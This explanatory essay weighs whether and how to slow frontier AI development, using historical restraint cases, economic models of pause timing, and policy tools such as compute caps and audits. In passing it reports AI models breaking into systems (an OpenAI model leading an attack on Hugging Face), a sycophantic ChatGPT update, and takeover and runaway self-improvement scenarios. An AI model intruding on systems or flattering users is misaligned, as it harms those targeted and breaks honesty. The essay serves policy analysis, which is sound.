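The restraint on editing human embryos has been cheaper and has covered far more countries. After 2012, a tool called CRISPR made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen point. A change made in an embryo can pass to all its descendants. *Trust in Science* (2017) describes how scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s, with informal discussions, a published call to hold back and then a conference. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited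 embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval and avoided supervision. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. At least 70 countries now prohibit the practice.

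The ban did not stop one determined scientist, and the rest of the world found out only after the girls were born. But nobody rushed to copy him. Grace finds this encouraging because so many countries held back without a treaty, even though she thinks editing could make a country more competitive. So far, though, there has been little temptation to edit embryos. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, and a government that wanted more intelligent soldiers would have to wait about 20 years for the children to grow up. Investors have begun to show more interest, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

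### The price of giving up nuclear power

Nuclear power was already a working industry when countries began to restrain it. Local opponents defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last of them in 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that such countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion in value a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. The deaths were mostly from air pollution, since countries that didn't build reactors often burned coal.

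The United States never banned nuclear power but made it much more expensive. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Other researchers also blame high interest rates and badly managed projects, so the rules may not account for the full increase.

Restricting deployment also slowed the development of nuclear technology. Until about 1970, each doubling of total reactor capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as has since happened with solar panels. If that fraction were 20 per cent, three doublings would cut the cost almost in half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). When companies stopped building reactors, they stopped learning how to build them more cheaply and safely, and the high cost then became another reason not to build. AI Impacts is very unsure whether AI would follow the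 same pattern, because a lab can learn a great deal from a model it never sells.

Italy could give up nuclear reactors without fear of being conquered, and it could buy electricity from France, which had kept building them. The competitive disadvantage for Italy was higher electricity bills, which voters evidently tolerated.

### A treaty that the Soviet Union ignored

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, came into force in March 1975. It now has 188 member states but no inspection system, partly because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

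The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially did civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

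Imperiale and Casadevall call the treaty a remarkable achievement and note that there have been no documented biological attacks by one state on another in its 50 years. They don't discuss the Soviet programme. The treaty may have strengthened a taboo on using these weapons, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from making them. The United States kept to the agreement for almost two decades while its main rival broke it. It could do so because it had nuclear weapons and its generals had never much valued germs, which are slow and hard to control.

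### How does AI compare?

| Technology | Commercial value | Who had to hold back | Could others see a violation? | Was the restraint lifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High, but years away | Laboratories that mostly shared one funder | Sometimes, when scientists published | Yes, after seven months, under rules that were later relaxed |
| US supersonic airliner | Low without subsidies | One government | Easily | Trump ordered an end to the overland ban in 2025 |
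| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Any well-equipped fertility laboratory | Only after a birth | No |
| Nuclear power | High, but spread across the public | Each government separately | Easily | In some countries |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Every state | Rarely | No, but the Soviet Union never complied |
| Frontier AI | Very high | A handful of labs, mostly in two countries | Data centres yes, the work inside them less so | A pause would be temporary by design |

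Judged by commercial value, AI is the hardest technology in the table to slow or stop. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Much of the benefit of nuclear power was cleaner air, which companies could not charge for, but an AI lab can charge for most of what it provides. Maas adds that states found it easier to abandon projects that earned nothing until they were finished, whereas AI companies can sell every model along the way.

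The small number of frontier labs is the best reason for optimism, since it is far easier to negotiate with five companies than with every fertility clinic in the world. But some of these labs are in rival countries, and the number of organisations that can build a model of a given strength keeps growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years, so a rule aimed at a handful of companies might eventually have to cover hundreds.

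Large data centres are easy to find, but AI Impacts points out that one training a new AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible remedy in which governments would track chip production and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause between two countries can last only while each still has time to respond to the other's secret advance, so monitoring would also have to be quick. The Soviet programme ran for well over a decade before outsiders could prove how large it was.

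Governments have also failed to agree on inspections before a race began. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one lesson researchers have drawn from this is that rivals won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

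AI may also need stricter compliance than the other technologies did. The danger from nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of power plants, so a ban that stops most plants removes most of the danger. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a ban that 95 per cent of developers obeyed might not be enough. Partial compliance would still help with less extreme dangers, such as badly isolated AI agents breaking into computer systems.

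### Were these technologies worth having?

Grace, Maas and AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of restraint, which biases their examples towards success. Nobody can calculate how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a full list of the dangerous technologies that people wanted to stop. Maas replies that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they cancelled, and tend to assume afterwards that the cancelled ones would never have worked. Both biases are real, and it isn't clear which is larger. A few well-documented cases refute the claim that restraint is impossible, but they can't show how likely it is to work for AI.

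A more serious problem for these examples of restraint is that the technologies may never have been worth much. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range. The supersonic airliner is a poor example for a similar reason. Boeing would not build one without public money, and Concorde never recovered its development costs. The ban on supersonic flight over land did make supersonic travel less profitable, but airlines may not have bought many of the aircraft even without it, because the aircraft burned so much fuel. The United States sacrificed little by giving up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union, which wanted them more, did not give them up. Restraint in gene editing hasn't been tested much, because the temptation to use it hasn't yet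 been strong enough.

Grace turns the objection around by arguing that an AI system that would probably kill its builders is worthless to them too. She compares building one to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty. But sand is unpleasant from the first mouthful, whereas AI models have been useful so far, and the labs disagree about when the next one will be too dangerous to build.

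The objection doesn't apply to recombinant DNA, which scientists already expected to be valuable when they paused their research and which became the basis of an enormous industry. The pause is good evidence that a research community can stop for several months and use the time to write rules, but weaker evidence that companies with billions of dollars invested would do the same for a year or two.

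Nuclear power is the best example of societies holding back a valuable technology. France built dozens of reactors, so the technology clearly worked, but Italy closed its own, and the restraint has lasted for decades. AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that the benefits were spread so widely that perhaps no single company or official was ever strongly tempted to pursue them. That weakens the comparison with AI labs, but governments are supposed to care about benefits to the public, and several still rejected nuclear power. They may well have been wrong to, because if AI Impacts' estimates are right, this caution killed thousands of people a year.

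## When is slower progress better, according to economic models?

Slower progress is better if the extra time reduces a danger by enough to outweigh what is lost by waiting. For AI, nobody knows the size of either amount. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models that show which quantities matter to the choice, though not what their values are. In most of these models, a delay is worthwhile if some of the possible harm is irreversible and people learn something useful while they wait. If they learn nothing, waiting can make a catastrophe more likely.

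### Waiting for bad news

Suppose schools come to rely on chatbots and later find that pupils who use them learn less. By then, the schools may be unable to go back. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this kind of mistake. In the model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage worth between one and five times its output, and half of those sectors can't switch back. The damage grows as the technology improves, because a program that writes better can, for example, produce more convincing disinformation.

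At the start there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever come, and one that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each quiet year is therefore good news, and after 20 of them the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent. A sector should switch as soon as

extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

The least harmful sectors pass this test first. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, in which the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the rule gives these results:

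| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The better technology should spread more slowly. Its adoption starts slightly earlier but takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with about 43 years for the other technology. One reason is that the damage it could do also grows faster. Another is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so delaying it by a few years loses only a small part of them, while an irreversible disaster could outweigh them all. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

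Private firms switch too early because they ignore some of the damage, which is an externality. In one illustration, a firm counts only the square root of the harm, so it treats damage of four times its output as if it were twice its output. All sectors then switch after about 31 years instead of 43. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the social media companies that carry it.

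The model's weakest assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the model, no sector should adopt the slower-growing technology for about the first 18 years, yet everyone becomes steadily more confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. That is sometimes true, but OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in a ChatGPT update that became obvious within three days of the update's release.

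The model also covers only the adoption of a technology. It assumes the technology improves at the same rate whatever anyone decides, so the result supports schools and banks adopting AI gradually, but doesn't directly support labs training stronger models more slowly.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

If people can learn about a technology only by using it, the case for slower progress tends to reverse. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption.

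Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for two kinds of learning. *Learning by doing* means scaling a technology up and seeing what happens, which may spread something harmful that nobody can withdraw. *Learning by waiting* means holding the technology at its present scale so that slow side effects have time to appear, but this delays the benefits.

In one model, a single firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or the harm. The firm favors scaling up more than society does because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. The firm may also know things the regulator doesn't.

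Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up the technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes and pays no tax. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

They prove that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case result than the adaptive speed limit across all the ways the firm might learn and all the ways it might be keener on the technology than society is. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later.

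A simple cap can do so well because it still lets a lab hold back when its private tests reveal a risk. Suppose a regulator lets a lab offer a new model to 5 million people this year, but the lab stops at 2 million because its tests suggest that the model is good at helping thieves. Society benefits from those tests even though the regulator never saw them, because if even a firm that is too eager to release wants to hold back, society should want that too. If the tests go well instead and the lab wants 50 million users, the cap keeps it to 5 million until the regulator has evidence of its own.

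That reasoning fails if a firm can have bad reasons to be slow. A dominant company might delay a useful product to protect sales of an older one, and nobody else would gain from the delay. The model rules this out by assumption. It also includes only one firm, and the regulator must be able to calculate its own best path, which nobody can yet do for AI.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extended the model to cases where waiting gives people time to make a bad technology safe, and found that the same kind of rule was still best. Neither theorem implies that AI should go slower, because a regulator confident that AI was safe would set the limit so high that no lab ever reached it.

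### How much danger is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much *existential risk*, here meaning the chance of human extinction, people should accept in return for faster growth. The paper was published in a journal in 2024.

In Jones's first example, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. Each year's risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of consumption (1 per cent × 6), which is less than the 10 per cent gain. As people get richer, however, they value life more highly relative to consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the risk cancels the gain and they should stop running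 the AI.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, which economists call log utility, they should run the AI for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one-in-three risk of extinction over that time. If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2 per cent chance of extinction a year, they should not run it at all under either assumption, because 2 per cent × 6 is already more than 10 per cent.

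Jones's second model calculates the largest risk worth taking in a single gamble at the start, followed by faster growth if humanity survives. The parameter γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. It is 1 for log utility and 2 when each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before.

| γ | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption at once |
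|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

Unlimited wealth is worth little when γ is 2. On Jones's scale, a year of life today scores 6, and no amount of money can raise the score above 7. Even without AI, ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would raise the average score of future years to about 6.5, with later years counting for less. So wealth from AI can add at most half a point out of 7, or about 7 per cent, and isn't worth a risk of extinction greater than that.

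Longer life changes the answer because a second century of life is about as good as the first, whereas a second car is not. When γ is 2 or 3, a society that expects AI to halve its death rate should accept a risk of more than one in four. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree strongly about it if one thinks only about new gadgets and the other thinks about cures for cancer.

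With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves lifespans alone, because more is at stake. If AI doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation gains too. The 91 per cent figure depends on a constant birth rate, so the population keeps growing as people live longer. Jones found that the limit was 50 per cent in a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year.

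The most important omission from Jones's calculations is any way to make AI safer. Jones acknowledged that waiting may be best while safety work lowers the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk cannot be reduced further. They are therefore better suited to deciding whether to build a dangerous AI than when to build it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added the option of a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the original code had missed some of the best solutions and that, once it was corrected, a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

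Jones also treated a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, and they would accept less of it than his tables suggest. He described his extinction risks of 1 and 2 per cent a year as "completely made up".

### Would people alive today want to wait?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about AI, takes the argument about longer life much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without a major medical advance.

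People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would end ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect another 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below

1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

Usually people can also launch later, after more safety work. Each year of waiting then lowers the risk at launch, but some people die before they can benefit. The delay that gives people the most years of life on average is

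delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 and 0.07 per cent. If the bracket comes to less than 1, the best time is now. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, for example, the best delay is 2.6 years. The formula also gives these results:

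| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

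Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it at a slow or moderate pace. Very fast work needs only a short delay, and very slow work reduces the risk too little to justify a long one. The best delay also depends on how much people care about the distant future. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, someone who discounts later years at 3 per cent a year should wait 29 years instead of launching at once, because centuries of extra life count for less.

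Bostrom thinks safety researchers will learn fastest just after the first *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work, is built, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He advises moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He warns that a badly timed or badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing the work into secret military projects. The old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

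The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 97 per cent limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom's death rate also makes short delays look worse than they are. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives an average of 40 more years of life, but deaths come mostly in old age, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the population a year. With that rate in the formula, the 8-month delay in the table becomes about 11 years. That is too long, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the lower rate is much closer to the truth for a delay of a year or two.

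A high average can also obscure how unevenly the benefits are shared. By the same arithmetic, launching a system that was certain to kill 96 in every 100 people would be worthwhile, because the survivors would live so long that average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 56 years. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each extra year of a long life, which leads to more cautious results, though not drastically so.

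The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also thinks that most people would refuse even a small chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom states that his paper considers only existing people, and he wrote in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely and future generations counted. His conclusion therefore depends on a moral choice that he doesn't defend in this paper, and people who reject that choice have little reason to accept his dates.

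### What a year's pause could achieve

An AI model can do harm before it is released, as the OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face did while it was for internal research. Bostrom's basic model leaves this out because it treats AI as dangerous only at the moment of launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) separates two kinds of danger, using a distinction from an earlier book of Bostrom's. *State hazard* comes from being in a dangerous situation, such as having a powerful model running, and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a new situation, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows.

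Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines the two in one equation for the monthly hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

*F* is the capability of the strongest model, and *speed* is how much that capability increases in a month. The state hazard is *h*, and *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

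The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the hazard over every month, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's scenario covers the same 18 months of rapid progress as his model of three racing labs. At full speed, *H* is 1.386, which gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, half of it from each kind of hazard.

Slowing down doesn't help by itself. Suppose the lab took twice as long over every improvement and learned nothing from the extra time. The step hazard would stay the same, because the lab would still take the same steps. The state hazard would double, because each model would run for twice as long. The total hazard would rise from 1.386 to 2.079, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 per cent.

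A pause helps if researchers use it well. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 to *S*, so a year adds 1.03. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, every later hazard falls to 36 per cent of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard drops from 1.386 to 0.49, which implies a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. The existing model also poses a small risk during the pause, which raises the chance to 40 per cent.

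If the research produces nothing, the same pause only adds a year of exposure to the existing model:

| A 12-month pause at the start, if safety research is | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| (No pause) | 1.386 | 75% |
| As productive as Gan assumes | 0.511 | 40% |
| Half as productive | 0.849 | 57% |
| Completely unproductive | 1.414 | 76% |

These figures are judgments, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, whose worked example supplied the 75 per cent, also guessed that strict outside limits on each company's risk would lower it to 40 per cent. Gan treated those limits as equivalent to a year's pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce that fall. The 40 per cent is therefore an input to the model rather than evidence that a pause would work.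 If the chance at full speed were only 25 per cent, the same pause would reduce it to about 10 per cent.

The model is more useful for studying when to pause. An early pause adds little risk because the first model isn't very dangerous, and what the lab learns reduces the risk from then on. Near the end of the period, the state hazard, which comes from keeping the current model running, is about 0.6 a month. A lab that paused for a month then and learned nothing would face a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe from that hazard alone. In Gan's scenario, a pause with the usual level of safety research does more harm than good if it starts after about month 16.

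This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. He expects stronger models to make safety research more productive, so Gan tested what would happen if its productivity tripled over the period. Pausing at the start was still best. The best time moved to the ninth month only if half of the early knowledge also became obsolete as models improved, and even then the later pause lowered the final risk only from 30 to 27 per cent. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. Amodei thinks current models are already good subjects for safety research, which is an argument for not waiting much longer to pause.

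Gan's main result concerns whether a government can promise both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a limit on the delay. In the scenario, the ceiling is about 5 per cent a month and the delay is at most a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even if the lab devoted all its compute to safety, that would take 17 months at the assumed productivity. The lab has 30 months, including the permitted delay, so it could succeed. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

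A lab could come close to this limit by spending the first year entirely on safety and then carrying out the development it would have done at full speed. Compute quadruples in a year, so capability research would then need only an eighth of the lab's compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 8 per cent even if safety research were only 69 per cent as productive as assumed. The lab's customers would get nothing for two and a half years, which few companies could survive without outside support.

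A lab can also free up compute for safety research by cutting services to customers, without delaying any new capability. In the allocation paper, Gan calculated that doing this, mostly early on, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Customers would get 11.5 per cent less service over the 18 months.

### Where the models disagree

The models differ in some factual assumptions that researchers might eventually settle, such as how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous. They also differ in value judgments that no experiment will settle, such as whether to count people who haven't been born.

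| Quantity | What the models assume |
|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 20% (Acemoglu and Lensman); 1–2% a year (Jones); anything from 1 to 99% (Bostrom); 75% (Gan) |
| What reduces the danger, or people's uncertainty about it | Time (Acemoglu and Lensman); use and time (Koh and Sanguanmoo); steady safety work (Bostrom); compute spent on safety research (Gan); nothing (Jones) |
| Harm that happens while people wait | Lost output (Acemoglu and Lensman); deaths from ordinary causes (Bostrom); danger from existing models, and worse service for customers (Gan) |
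| How much of the damage is permanent | Damage in half of the affected sectors (Acemoglu and Lensman); all of it (Jones, Bostrom and Gan) |
| How fast the value of extra consumption falls | It doesn't fall (Acemoglu and Lensman); slowly or quickly, with very different results (Jones) |
| Effect of AI on lifespan | None (Acemoglu and Lensman, Gan); up to double (Jones); another 1,400 years (Bostrom) |
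| Whose lives count | Existing and future people (Jones); existing people only (Bostrom) |

None of the five models includes a rival that speeds up or catches up when someone else slows down, although this is the central problem in models of AI races. Gan comes closest by limiting the delay to 12 months, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Even if a two-year delay were best for the world as a whole, it might be impossible for one lab or country to carry out alone.

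## What rules could set the pace of AI?

A common rule could slow every lab at once, which no lab can do alone. Governments already have some power to stop a company from selling an AI model, but very little over what the company trains and uses internally. Most 2026 proposals aim to extend that power to internal training and use, and nearly all depend on inspectors seeing what a lab does with its chips.

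### Powers that governments already have

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). It is unclear whether the Commission can also stop a dangerous experiment, because the Act exempts research. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, some lawyers argued that this exemption puts the labs' internal tests beyond the Act's reach. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, which may soon settle the question.

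The Act also requires extra scrutiny of highly capable models, and it presumes that a model is highly capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list several ways to stay under such a threshold and still get a strong model. A company can adapt an existing model, train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model compute for longer each time somebody uses it. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the first stage of training took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute when the EU drafted the Act. Labs now rely much more on other methods, so the compute used in that first stage is a worse guide to what a model can do.

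American law is weaker on paper, but the government has used it more forcefully. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

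Export controls can evidently take a model off the market. But Congress wrote them to govern what Americans supply to foreigners, and they include no test of a model's safety. A lab that has to withdraw a model can still train the next one. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information, so a lab can't easily tell what would satisfy officials. Officials have wide discretion and outsiders can't check how they use it, which is close to what opponents of steering fear.

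California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These laws inform the public about dangers but give no one the power to stop them. Compulsory testing may do little to stop them either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools.

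### Rationing compute

Governments could instead limit what goes into AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers four tentative options, developed in less than a week, two of which limit compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that limiting compute is attractive because compute is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it to matter.

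The simplest option is a pause. Every chip would have to serve outside customers with existing models or stand idle, so inspectors would only have to confirm that nothing else was running. A lab could still prepare by generating training data in advance, and its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. A more serious drawback is that a pause leaves no compute for safety research. In the economic models, a pause appears worthwhile only if researchers learn something from it, so the version easiest to enforce gives up much of the benefit. The AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap.

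Its second option sets minimum shares of a lab's compute for particular uses. In its example, a lab would spend at least 70 per cent on outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors would have to check that the customers were real and that their business wasn't helping to train the next model. Otherwise a lab could pay another company to generate training data with the lab's models and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations.

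The safety share is harder to police, because most research makes models both safer and more capable, and a lab understands its own experiments far better than an auditor does. The AI Futures Project would therefore make labs publish the work, so that if a lab used its safety chips to make models more capable, its rivals would get the results for free. But a lab that must publish everything may avoid testing its best models, for fear of revealing how they work, and safety research on outdated models is less useful. The AI Futures Project proposes starting the share at about 5 per cent, allowing some approved secrets, and raising the share if the arrangement works.

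Guaranteeing customers 70 per cent of compute would let labs keep earning money while they slow down. But it would largely rule out Gan's alternative of taking compute for safety from customers. In his model, that alternative did almost as well as the best rule he tested that also cut capability research.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate a milder version with an invented lab:

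| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

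Auditing such a cap means accounting for every hour that each chip runs. Dean and Larsen propose that each lab log who ran each job, on which chips, and with which model and data. The lab would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it claimed were unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would then check the figures. The worst loopholes are undeclared chips and capability research labelled as something else. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a lab tried hard to cheat. Nobody has yet tested that estimate on an uncooperative lab.

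It is also unclear who could impose any of this. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could require pacing almost immediately. A reader of its blog replied that no federal statute mentions compute shares or limits on capabilities. The president's emergency economic powers look like a doubtful basis for such a rule since the Supreme Court ruled that they don't cover peacetime tariffs, and the Defense Production Act is meant to increase factory output rather than restrict data centres. The reader expected a new law to take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another reader answered that Congress had passed emergency laws within days of the September 2001 attacks. Four to six years seems right for ordinary politics, but a serious AI accident could shorten that.

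### A waiting period for new models

The third option targets *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the work that produces their successors. A lab could use a model to help with its research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a model were completed in January, the lab could offer it to customers immediately but could not use it to help build its successor until October.

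Such a rule has little effect when progress is slow and a large one when it is fast. Suppose each model does all the work of building the next. If that takes two years, adding nine months extends each generation to 33 months, less than 40 per cent longer. If it takes one month, each generation takes ten months, or ten times as long. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule because they expect it to change little. The public would also get each model before the lab could use it for research, which would reduce the secrecy that makes a slowdown among rivals hard to sustain.

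Inspectors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. A programmer who asks a new model to fix a data centre's software may or may not be helping to build its successor. Another reader of the blog said it is hard to tell when training ends, since labs keep adjusting their models. The same reader worried that labs would build more capable models without learning how they behave in real use.

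Inspectors would also have to count chips under this rule. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on research requires a compute audit, because a lab could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the limit.

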